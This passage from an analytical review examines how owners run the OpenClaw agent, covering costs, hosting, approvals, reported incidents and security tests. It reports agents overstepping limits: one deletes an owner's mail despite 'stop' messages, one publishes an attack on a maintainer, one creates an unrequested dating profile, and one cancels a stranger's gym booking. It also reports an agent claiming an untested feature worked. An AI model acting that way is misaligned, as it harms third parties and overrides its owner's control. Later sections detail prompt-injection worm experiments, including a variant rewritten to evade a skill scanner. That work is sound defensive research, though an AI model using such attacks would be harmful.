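OpenRouter records only requests that pass through its service, and it ranks only programs that identify themselves. Its record omits owners who enter an API key directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and those who sign in with a ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot subscription, both of which OpenClaw supports.

These routes may have carried much of the traffic. The Next Web describes Claude as the preferred model for open-source agents before the April change, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth on OpenRouter in early March. Both can be true if most Claude users had subscriptions. For the same reason, GPT-6 Luna's 1.2% is poor evidence that few owners use OpenAI's models.

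Public numbers for the other routes are scarce. NVIDIA's *Stepfun ai* (2026) reports that Step 5 Preview received 22 million calls in 30 days on Nvidia's free service, from all kinds of programs. CodeSOTA's *OpenClaw* (2026) recorded 139.8 billion tokens over 2.4 million OpenClaw requests in August, or about 58,000 tokens per request. If Nvidia's calls were that long, they would total 1.3 trillion tokens, enough for a high place in OpenClaw's monthly ranking.

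Models that run on the owner's hardware leave no record with any provider. OpenClaw can start a local model server when the agent needs it and shut it down after a period without requests. Owners with private documents have a good reason to run models locally, so provider records probably omit some of the more careful users.

Tokens are also an uneven measure of people. Each provider divides text into tokens in its own way, and OpenRouter warns that counts from different providers are not directly comparable. Differences between owners matter much more. By OpenClaw's estimates, half-hourly heartbeats come to about 144 million tokens a month with the full history and at most 7.2 million without it. Suppose that 95 owners run the lighter setup on a DeepSeek model and five run the heavier one on Step 5 Preview:

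5 × 144 million = 720 million tokens on Step 5 Preview

95 × 7.2 million = 684 million tokens on DeepSeek

Step 5 Preview would lead the ranking with 51% of the tokens, although 95% of the owners had chosen DeepSeek.

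## Users' own accounts of messaging, always-on running, cost and supervision

Token records show how many tokens agents use, but not whether their owners intended that use. Owners have written a great deal about this, mostly on Reddit. They also describe where they run their agents, what they let the agents access and how closely they supervise them.

### Two collections of Reddit posts

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026, found by searching for "openclaw", "clawdbot" and "moltbot". A language model picked out 187,479 in which the writers seemed to describe their own use. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then labelled each of these by what the writer cared about (affordability or privacy, for example), which part of the agent this concerned, and whether the writer got what they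 wanted. The main analysis covers the 73,093 that had enough detail.

People checked the labels on two small samples. In a sample of 50 posts, 90% of those the first filter kept were genuine first-person accounts, and the filter found 78% of the genuine accounts. Six coders, working in pairs, reviewed GPT-5 mini's labels on a separate 400 posts. Depending on the question, 90% to 99% of its labels matched theirs. However, the coders saw the model's labels before choosing their own, and Ma and colleagues had used the same 400 posts to refine the coding rules. The model was much less reliable on rare categories than on common ones.

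The percentages are shares of posts, not people. Ma and colleagues could not tell which posts had the same author, so an annoyed owner who wrote thirty comments could be counted thirty times. All the posts come from one site and from three months when most users were early adopters. Most of the posts probably predate 4 April, when Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw in its flat-fee plans. A few may be advertising, since two of the paper's quotations recommend the same hosted product and write its name identically, as "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)".

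Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, looked only at security. They searched more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July, found 162 that described a concrete security concern, and collected the advice in their comments. The two collections overlap in time and may share some posts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

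### How often owners got what they wanted

Ma and colleagues counted a wish as met if the writer described it as supported, and as unmet if the writer described it as threatened, frustrated or unavailable. The rounded counts below are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| What the post concerned | Posts | Wish met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent used and what it cost | 9,483 | 35.3% |
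| Security, privacy and limits on the agent's reach | about 7,200 | 44.4% |
| Seeing what the agent had done | about 2,200 | 56.4% |
| Approvals and other human oversight | about 2,000 | 67.7% |
| All posts in the analysis | 73,093 | 54.6% |

Ma and colleagues divided the agent into 18 parts, and cost had the lowest rate. People rarely write about a bill that matches what they expected, so this rate does not mean that 65% of owners were unhappy with their bills.

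The 67.7% for human oversight includes owners who were glad to have a checkpoint, such as one whose single fixed rule for outgoing messages was "nothing sends without a human". It does not measure the share of owners who used approvals or the share of actions that a person checked.

The rate was only 29.4% in posts mainly about the effort of watching the agent. Ma and colleagues conclude that delegating work brings the burden of supervision whatever method the owner uses. But people seldom mention this effort unless it bothers them, so the category was likely to contain mostly complaints.

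### Messaging apps, accounts and other people

Neither Reddit study counted which messaging apps people used. Telegram comes up several times in the remarks they quote, and Discord at least once, but these are too few mentions to rank the apps. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers for OpenClaw, lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage, Google Chat and Microsoft Teams among the supported services. According to Bitdoze, a site with setup guides, OpenClaw now also has its own phone and desktop apps, which connect to the gateway and let people control it remotely from a phone.

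Some owners heard from their agents too often. One complained of getting a Telegram message after every run, even when the agent's script had found nothing new. Heartbeats had the opposite problem because they were silent by default.

An agent can send messages from its own account or its owner's. On Telegram and Discord it usually has a bot account. WhatsApp requires a phone number, so the owner has to get a second one or let the agent use theirs. One owner in Ma and colleagues' collection was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. In the *Agents of Chaos* (2026) experiment, researchers encouraged their OpenClaw agents to open ProtonMail e-mail accounts, which took a lot of human help. The agents then answered routine e-mails themselves and asked their owners on Discord about suspicious ones.

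Giving an agent a separate account keeps its messages from going out under the owner's name only if it can't also reach the owner's accounts. Akhond and colleagues quote someone who installed OpenClaw on their PC, connected Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on their Discord and Instagram without permission. The person doesn't mention connecting Instagram in the quotation, so the agent may have used a browser where they were already logged in.

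Other people can often write to the agent too. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists outsiders who send it a direct message, participants in a public channel, and anyone who controls a web page, document or e-mail that it reads. OpenClaw's list of permitted senders applies only to people who write to the agent directly.

One owner wrote on Reddit that, thanks to their precautions, the bot "checked the Telegram ID" of someone who messaged it, refused the request and ended the conversation. If the model made that check, the message had already passed the gateway, and the owner was relying on the model's judgement. A list of permitted senders would have stopped the message before it reached the model.

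Some people share an agent on purpose. One owner runs OpenClaw as an assistant for their immediate family, and DigitalOcean recommends its "Personal" server size for one to five users. Sharing carries a risk because OpenClaw's approvals do not isolate users from one another, so a teenager who can message the family agent may be able to have it read a parent's files.

### What 48 heartbeats a day cost

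One owner in Ma and colleagues' study discovered that they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-priced model, and 48 heartbeats a day was the usual default. At each heartbeat, the agent silently checked whether anything was scheduled, so the owner had little chance of noticing before looking at the bill.

Even a check that finds nothing costs money. Julio, in *Reducing OpenClaw Heartbeat Token Usage*, explains that every heartbeat uses tokens for the system prompt (the standing instructions), the agent's identity and HEARTBEAT.md. Suppose that this comes to 20,000 input tokens and that the model costs $3 per million, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in May:

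48 × 20,000 = 960,000 tokens a day

0.96 × $3 = $2.88 a day

The 20,000 is an illustrative number, not a measurement of this owner's agent. The cost depends heavily on it, as a comparison with OpenClaw's own estimates shows:

| Input tokens per wake-up | Tokens a day | Cost a day | Cost over 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 (top estimate for a fresh session) | 240,000 | $0.72 | $21.60 |
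| 20,000 (illustration) | 960,000 | $2.88 | $86.40 |
| 100,000 (estimate with the full conversation history) | 4.8 million | $14.40 | $432 |

These figures leave out the model's short replies and any discounts for repeated text.

Users have been billed as much as the bottom row shows. Notebookcheck reports that one user's agent sent about 25 requests in one night to Claude Opus, a more expensive model, in effect to check whether it was daytime yet. Each request carried 120,000 tokens and cost about $0.75, for a total of nearly $19. If the owner only wanted a reminder the next morning, a scheduled job could have delivered it with a single run.

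In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an owner who ran OpenClaw on a small Nvidia computer board also mentions people losing $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat. This may be the same story retold. The owner spent over $400 on Claude in a week and recommends running the agent on a $10-a-month MiniMax subscription instead.

GraphScope's *OpenClaw Users* (2026) also lists complaints about conversation histories that grew without limit and system prompts of 29,000 characters. These make every message more expensive, including the ones the owner sends, so an owner could switch off the heartbeat and still get a large bill. One Reddit user found the agent sending more than 100,000 input tokens in response to the word "test". Another used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour to play a song, change the volume and look up their API key usage.

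Alerts did not always help. The owner who typed "test" had set one at 40,000 tokens, after which the agent was supposed to shorten the conversation. Ma and colleagues recommend a spending limit that the agent can't exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. They also want bills to show what triggered each charge, so that owners can tell idle wake-ups from work they requested.

Owners who controlled their costs often did so by changing how they paid. One got more use out of a $40-a-month GitHub Copilot plan than out of $100 worth of Claude team accounts. Another switched entirely to models running on their own hardware. Others compared the agent's cost with the cost of what it replaced. One reported replacing sales software that cost $3,900 a year with OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which together cost $40 a month.

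All these accounts of heartbeats describe versions before 2.0, so owners of newer versions may have different intervals and costs.

### Dedicated machines, rented servers and everyday computers

The people quoted by Ma and colleagues and by Akhond and colleagues often explain why they chose a particular kind of machine, but neither team counted how many owners used each kind.

People who bought a dedicated computer wanted one that could stay on all day and held none of their personal files. The news article *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac minis sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run agents around the clock. On its website, OpenClaw quotes users who describe the agent as an assistant with its own computer. The project chose these testimonials, and they are all enthusiastic. *Who is OpenClaw for?* is a less favourable account by someone who installed the program, ran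 it for a while and could not work out who needed it.

A dedicated machine can be a virtual one on hardware the user already owns. One Reddit user creates a separate virtual machine for each agent on a home server, to isolate the agents from one another and from the owner's files.

Others rented a server for the same separation. One chose Amazon's Lightsail service "to avoid it having access to my files". Another praised the hosting company Contabo for making OpenClaw easy to set up. A third had moved from self-hosting to a managed service and wrote that "my weekends came back", which suggests maintenance had taken up much of their free time. Rented servers have their own risk, since nearly all the exposed gateways that Hunt.io traced were on them.

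Owners who used an everyday computer avoided the extra expense, and the agent could work directly with their programs and files. One owner ran the agent on an old Surface Pro tablet and found it slow. On a shared computer, other people may also be able to read the agent's settings. A Reddit user found that every account on the machine could read their configuration file, including its access tokens.

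If someone rents a server to keep the agent away from their documents but gives it access to their main e-mail account, the agent can still read many of those documents as attachments.

### Why owners widen or limit access

Ma and colleagues report that owners kept extending what the agent could do. A user who could not code wanted it to open programs and search the web. Another had it write a script that paid for parking at the times when they used to get tickets. A third described letting the agent improve its own environment as their "biggest unlock". These people mostly saved time and did not describe better results than they could have achieved themselves.

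This pattern has less support than the size of the collection suggests. One researcher identified it by reading excerpts, 40 of which came from posts about autonomy and similar values. Those 40 covered the two most common outcomes, completed tasks and saved time, and writers of such posts got what they wanted about 93% of the time. So the excerpts came mainly from satisfied owners. They show why some people widened access, but not how many did.

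Owners who limited access usually did so to avoid possible harm. In posts about security and privacy, they mostly described risks from access they had already granted rather than harm they had suffered. One considered OpenClaw for their business but was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another used only local models for internal material so that no outside provider would see it. A third had run the agent for months and was becoming more worried about prompt injection because content filtering had not worked.

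Some of these fears were based on factual errors. The default configuration opened the gateway to anyone who found its address, but mainly in container installations. One user warned of this without limiting it to containers, and Ma and colleagues repeat the warning as a fact about how the software ships. The user's advice to turn on the sandbox and restrict the agent's tools was still sensible.

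Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions from 315 of the comments they collected:

| Suggestion | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Limit the agent's access to what each task needs | 27% |
| Isolate it in a container, virtual machine or similar | 17% |
| Monitor and log what it does | 14% |
| Check or avoid third-party skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
| Require a person's approval | 10% |
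| Restrict network access | 10% |

The advice was often specific. One commenter suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only propose code changes, so it could do useful work without being able to alter the main version. Another wrote "Never run this on bare metal" and recommended a Docker container with read-only permissions. A third told people to write their own skills and trust nothing on the marketplace.

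These are suggestions from people who comment on security posts, and many may not follow them. The GitHub survey can't show whether they do, because its finding of no sandboxes is unconfirmed and it would have missed a virtual machine or a restricted token.

Surveys cover users' attitudes more than their setups. Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used the program. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 3.18 for perceived risk, 3.21 for privacy concern and 3.90 for intention to keep using it. Users can evidently be moderately worried and still intend to continue, although those with more distrust were less inclined to. The sample was young and highly educated: 53% were under 30, 59% had a postgraduate degree and 42% were students. Du did not ask about hosts, apps or permissions.

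People without technical training may find it hardest to follow the advice. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, believe that such people are a growing part of the community, but give no count. They offer a skill that applies important security settings automatically. This could help people who would never edit a configuration file, but they would have to trust a third-party skill with those settings.

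### Approvals and checking the work

Ma and colleagues found that owners were happiest with controls they could set before a task or use after it, such as a fixed rule that a person must release every outgoing message, or a clear record of what the agent had done. One owner called a screen that displayed the agent's tool calls "a huge sanity saver". Requests for approval during a task caused most of the frustration, particularly when the owner had already approved the step or could not see the request.

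An owner with a Mac mini asked how to stop it requesting permission for things they had told it to do. Ma and colleagues treat this as a repeated request from OpenClaw, but macOS also has permission prompts, and OpenClaw's are off by default. Another user complained that they had opened "your claude app" and found a stalled approval, but that app may have been a different program. The figures on oversight may therefore include prompts from other software.

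A user who ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen reported the clearest problem with its own approvals. The dialogs never appeared, so the user kept a browser window open and authorised each step by hand. Ma and colleagues suggest sending approval requests through the messaging app the owner already uses. They also want an approval to last as long as the owner intended, so that the owner does not have to approve the same step twice.

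Some owners replaced approvals with an instruction to the agent. One commenter in Akhond and colleagues' study tells the agent to ask for confirmation before it makes any changes, then approves them. If this instruction is only a request in the chat or a workspace file, it works as long as it stays in the model's context and the model follows it.

Owners also had to check whether the agent had done the work. One added a rule to "verify before asserting" after the agent said an untested feature worked. Another found that when a model returned an empty answer, OpenClaw moved to the next fallback model without reporting an error, so the owner could have mistaken one model's work for another's.

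These people rarely gave up on agents after repeated failures. They changed the model or the host, went back to an older version, or gave the agent easier tasks. One owner found a small OpenAI model "kinda useless" but kept it, using it only to answer direct questions.

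## Incidents in which the agent's setup is known

In a few incidents, the people involved have disclosed at least part of the agent's setup. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of its owner's e-mails without her consent. The owner, Summer Yue, directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory and was one of those who had told their agents to ask first. The other incidents involve an agent called MJ Rathbun, a student named Jack Luo and an Australian gym customer named Andrew.

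| | Yue, February | MJ Rathbun, February | Luo, February | Andrew, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Mac mini | Virtual machine | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access | Several of her e-mail accounts | Its own accounts, including GitHub, and a blog | Enough to join websites | The gym's booking system |
| Channel | A chat app on her phone | Unknown | Unknown | WhatsApp |
| Model | Unknown | Several, names unknown | Unknown | Claude, version unknown |
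| Schedule | Worked on request | Scheduled jobs that it managed itself | Unknown | Worked on request |
| Supervision | Told to wait for consent | Replies of five to ten words | Told to join "other platforms" | Reported after each request |

Such cases prove that a combination of settings occurs in real use and can fail, but they can't show how often it fails. If one agent in a thousand had wrongly deleted its owner's mail, that would be 40 owners among the 40,000 active instances in OpenClaw's April telemetry. The press would probably have heard of very few of them, except those with a newsworthy job such as AI safety at Meta. Most of the details also come from the owners or the person harmed, who may misremember events or have reasons to prefer one version.

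### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's agent was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she added her personal inbox to the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox.

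Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent searched the inbox with a command-line mail program. It then announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue could see the commands in the chat, and at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's processes there.

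It is unclear how much mail she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that it "attempted to delete" them. The agent's commands refer to trashing the mail, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for a while, so she may have recovered some or all of it.

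Yue says the instruction was lost during compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each mail search added text to the conversation. When a conversation gets close to the limit, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older part with a shorter version, and the model no longer sees anything the shorter version omits. In her account, the shorter version kept the task of clearing the inbox but omitted the condition attached to it. Her toy inbox had never been large enough to trigger compaction, so her weeks of success with it had not tested this step.

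Yue was not certain that this was the whole cause. When someone suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own, she replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its workspace files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet." IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's apology, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," but this doesn't establish the cause either. Yue had by then complained to the agent that it was deleting mail without her approval, so it could have written this whether or not the original instruction was in its context during the deletions.

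Her wording may explain why she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message consisting only of the word "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot was just that word. If the readers were right, the gateway would have halted the agent on receiving "stop" alone, but it passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary text.

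The gateway enforces approval settings outside the model, so compaction could not have removed one. Yue evidently did not have to approve each command, but her settings are not public. Approvals may have been off, or she may have put the mail program on the allowlist to allow searches. An allowlist entry for the whole program would also have allowed deletions.

After the incident, the agent saved a rule in MEMORY.md requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file effectively survives compaction. The new rule is therefore harder to lose than the old one, but it is still an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

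James Wilson, an editor at the security news programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security (2026) that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it first. This is his impression, not a count. Yue already ran her agent on a separate computer, but to protect her inbox she would have had to limit what the agent could do in the account, for example by giving it permission to read mail but not delete it.

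### MJ Rathbun's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

MJ Rathbun was an agent whose job was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. Its operator isolated it much more carefully than most owners seem to, and told it not to ask for guidance. In February 2026, its GitHub account proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026). The post was about 1,100 words long.

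The operator came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine and had its own accounts, so it could not access the operator's personal data. This setup did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed its GitHub account and blog for its assigned work.

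The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, as The Decoder also reports. That would make it harder for any one company to notice a pattern of misuse. The operator didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell which one wrote the attack, or whether one model researched Shambaugh and another wrote about him.

The agent largely managed its own schedule. On the operator's instructions, it created recurring jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, look for new projects, submit code and answer comments. It also had to blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator therefore monitored the agent mainly through a public website, where anything harmful would already be online by the time they read it.

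The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reactions to its post, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional." The agent stayed online for six more days, and the operator did not explain why.

The statement includes the agent's SOUL.md, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down when it is right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" forbids the agent to be an "asshole" or leak private information and declares everything else "fair game". The agent published the attack with that rule in place. Shambaugh points out that the file is otherwise tame. It doesn't tell the agent to harm anyone and uses none of the usual tricks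 for getting around a model's safeguards.

It is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote the more combative lines. Some have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them. But the file, like OpenClaw's default version, also invites the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech first appeared or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and could have picked up ideas there.

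GitHub's public record supports the outline of the story. The code change, the attack and a later apology all fall within 59 hours of continuous activity. Details of the machine, the models and the supervision come only from the anonymous operator, who has published no logs and had a reason to play down their role. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials around it suggest that a "not" was left out.

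Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He favors the first explanation partly because the long posts appeared so quickly, contained factual errors and were written in a style quite unlike the operator's. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and might have wanted attention.

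These estimates come from one man, who was the target, but he argues in some detail against the explanation he prefers. His account is also safer to rely on than some of the coverage. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he writes that an Ars Technica reporter used quotations fabricated by AI.

Even if the operator did direct the attack, the published configuration allowed the agent to carry one out alone, because it could research a person, write about them and publish the result without anybody's approval. Requiring a person to approve each post would have taken the operator a few minutes a day and given them a chance to stop this post.

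### Jack Luo's dating profile

Luo's agent caused less harm, and its setup is much less well documented. Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, told the news agency AFP that he wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do. He instructed his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. It then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening potential dates.

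Luo had not asked for this. The profile described him as someone who would "build you a custom AI tool just because you mentioned a problem", and he said it didn't show who he really was. He was looking for love, but the agent had not found him a match by the time of his interview in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its instructions. MoltMatch was a new site for OpenClaw agents that appeared during the excitement over Moltbook, so "other platforms" could reasonably include it. Luo's instruction was vague, and he had given general permission without thinking of every site it covered. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to say whether an agent misbehaved because of its design or because its user told it to.

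Luo could have named the sites the agent was allowed to join, or asked it to show him any profile before publishing it. A sandbox would have helped only if it had cut the agent off from the internet, which would also have kept it from joining Moltbook. Nothing is known about his settings, so he may have had one of these controls and relaxed it for the experiment.

AFP also found that "June Wu", one of the most popular profiles on MoltMatch, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. A false profile on a site for agents may therefore be made by a person, and the only evidence that Luo's was not is his own description of what happened.

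### A gym waiting list in Australia

Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude and asked it to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The agent did something he hadn't asked for, even though he was in conversation with it throughout. The Australian broadcaster ABC published the story on 10 August 2026, and other outlets repeated it.

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that, a few minutes after the first request, the agent said it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked if it could move him to the top of the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

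The agent told Andrew that it had been testing whether the booking software checked who was cancelling a reservation. The software did not check, so the supposed test cancelled a real customer's reservation, and the agent could not restore it when Andrew told it to undo the change. A model's explanation of its actions is also generated text, so the agent may not have run the command for the reason it gave.

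Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, stresses that Andrew never asked the agent to remove anybody. But after the agent told him about the first flaw, he asked for a result that was difficult to achieve fairly. The agent had few legitimate ways to pursue it other than writing to the gym.

Sharma calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack, while Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, is more cautious about the claim of hacking. The agent changed another customer's reservation without permission, but this may not have taken much skill. If the booking software didn't check who was cancelling, it could have accepted an ordinary cancellation request with someone else's details in it.

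Several parts of the setup are unknown. The Indian Express supposes that Andrew reached Claude through an API key or Anthropic's command-line program, but he could also have had a subscription with extra usage. The version of Claude is also unknown, and it matters more than how he reached it, because versions may respond differently to a flaw they come across while doing a task.

It is also unclear whether Andrew had approvals switched on. If he did, and the agent used a shell command to contact the booking system, OpenClaw could have shown him the cancellation before it was sent. He would then have had to notice that the reservation in the command belonged to someone else. A plain-language summary of the plan would have been easier to judge, if the agent described the step accurately.

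Andrew finally had the agent write to the software's maker about the flaw. It sent the draft to him on WhatsApp first.

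## Controlled tests of the same agent with other models and permissions

Nobody knows whether a different model or an approval prompt would have stopped Andrew's agent from cancelling a stranger's place at the gym. Researchers can answer such questions by running the same attack many times and changing one part of the setup. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

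Attack success rates are comparable between setups only if both faced the same attacks, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two older collections of attacks and on its own. On the older collections, no more than 1% of attacks succeeded against either model. On the paper's own collection, 64.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 62.0% against Claude.

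### Different models in the same harness

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper also contains the survey of settings files, made a detailed comparison of models in OpenClaw using a worm, a self-spreading prompt injection. They ran OpenClaw version 2026.3.12 with default settings. The worm reached an agent through a web page, a ClawHub skill or a direct message from another agent in a shared chat. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent wrote the attacker's instructions into its own AGENTS.md, carried them out after a restart, and later included them in a reply to someone else.

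Each of five models went through 450 trials, 150 for each route:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

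With 450 trials, the margin of error is at most about five points, so the gap between Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 is not due to chance. But a better model didn't help equally against every attack route. GLM-5 resisted most of the web pages and direct messages, but the malicious skill succeeded against it in nine trials out of ten. An owner who switched from MiniMax M2.5 to GLM-5 would have gained almost no protection against malicious skills.

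The attacking agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 were six points apart after one attempt and 22 points apart after three. No owner was watching these conversations, and one who noticed the first attempt could have prevented the other two.

Zhang and colleagues used the rates to project how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. If an infected agent meets five others in each round of conversation, the expected number of new infections in the first round is five times the success rate:

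5 × 0.84 = 4.2 with MiniMax M2.5

5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi K2.5

In this projection, the worm survives even if owners clean up half of all infections every round. It dies out only if they do this and each agent meets just one other agent. The five contacts are an assumption, and an agent that talks only to its owner has no other agent to infect.

The experiment also replaced the real messaging services with a program that relayed messages between the test agents. In a real group chat, unrelated messages would surround the attack and people might notice it. Zhang and colleagues accept that the worm would probably spread more slowly in practice.

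The model made less difference in an evaluation from April 2026. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the MalSkills scanner) tested OpenClaw on 205 cases, ranging from inspecting a network to deleting files. Its results by category add up to 40 successful attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (19.5%) and 50 with Kimi K2.5 (24.4%). The full evaluation covered six products in little more than 1,200 interactions, so the researchers appear to have run each case about once, and a difference of ten cases could be chance.

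In both setups, 26 of the successes involved gathering information, such as looking up network settings or listing user accounts. Administrators do this every day, and an owner might well want an agent to do it. In the other 162 cases, 14 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 24 with Kimi K2.5. The 24 included four of the 14 attempts to obtain passwords or keys and three of the 15 attempts to send data out. No attempt of either kind succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini.

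Kimi K2.5 was the most resistant of five models in the worm experiment and the less resistant of two in April. The attacks and the other models differed, so the results don't conflict, but they make it hard to call any model safe in general.

### Different harnesses with the same model

Wang and colleagues also tested KimiClaw, a hosted service from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI. It is based on OpenClaw and used the same Kimi K2.5 model, but 84 of the 205 attacks succeeded, compared with 50 in ordinary OpenClaw. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. It was biggest for attacks that moved to other machines on the network, where eight of 12 succeeded in KimiClaw and one of 12 in OpenClaw. However, none of the 15 attacks that tried to send data out succeeded in KimiClaw, while three did in OpenClaw.

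It is unclear what made KimiClaw worse overall. According to Wang and colleagues, it passes requests from Kimi's website to an OpenClaw gateway, which still runs the tools. Its filter rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, which should lower the success rate. Looser permissions or a different host machine could explain the result, but the evaluation did not test them separately.

The other four products in the evaluation used different models as well as different harnesses. Their success rates ranged from 16% for MiniMax's MaxClaw to 55% for Tencent's QClaw, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. These results may have helped someone choosing between the products that spring, but they don't show whether the model or the harness was responsible for the differences.

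One conclusion about QClaw also rests on an arithmetic error. Wang and colleagues say QClaw's only effective protection is at the stage where the agent runs tools, because 17 of 84 attacks succeeded there. That count leaves out two of the five categories they assign to the stage. With all five included, 47 of 84 attacks succeeded (56%).

The worm experiment is a cleaner comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. With MiniMax M2.5 and the skill route, the worm succeeded in 91% of trials in OpenClaw and 57% in Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent had only 60 trials, so its true rate could be from about 44% to 69%, still well below OpenClaw's.

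Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Hermes Agent scanning skills at installation and loading a skill's full instructions only when a conversation calls for them. The scanner stopped the original version of the attack every time. The 57% is for a version the researchers rewrote to get past the scanner, so it measures the risk from an attacker who has studied Hermes Agent. This comparison left out the web route because Hermes Agent refuses to open addresses on a private network, where the test pages were.

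Hermes Agent is safer than OpenClaw with some models and less safe with others. *LITMUS* (2026) tested the same six models in both programs, with three runs per case. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent lowered the success rate from 58% to 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex but raised it from 56% to 76% for Qwen3.6-plus. The average change across all six models was about 12 points, ignoring direction. The gap between the most and least resistant models was 31 points in OpenClaw and 42 in Hermes Agent. The model therefore mattered more than the program, though these numbers somewhat exaggerate by how much, because a gap between extremes is naturally wider than an average change.

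*ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that success rates varied more between models than between harnesses. With 15 models in one harness, they ranged from 10.1% to 94.4%. With one model in six harnesses, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, they ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%.

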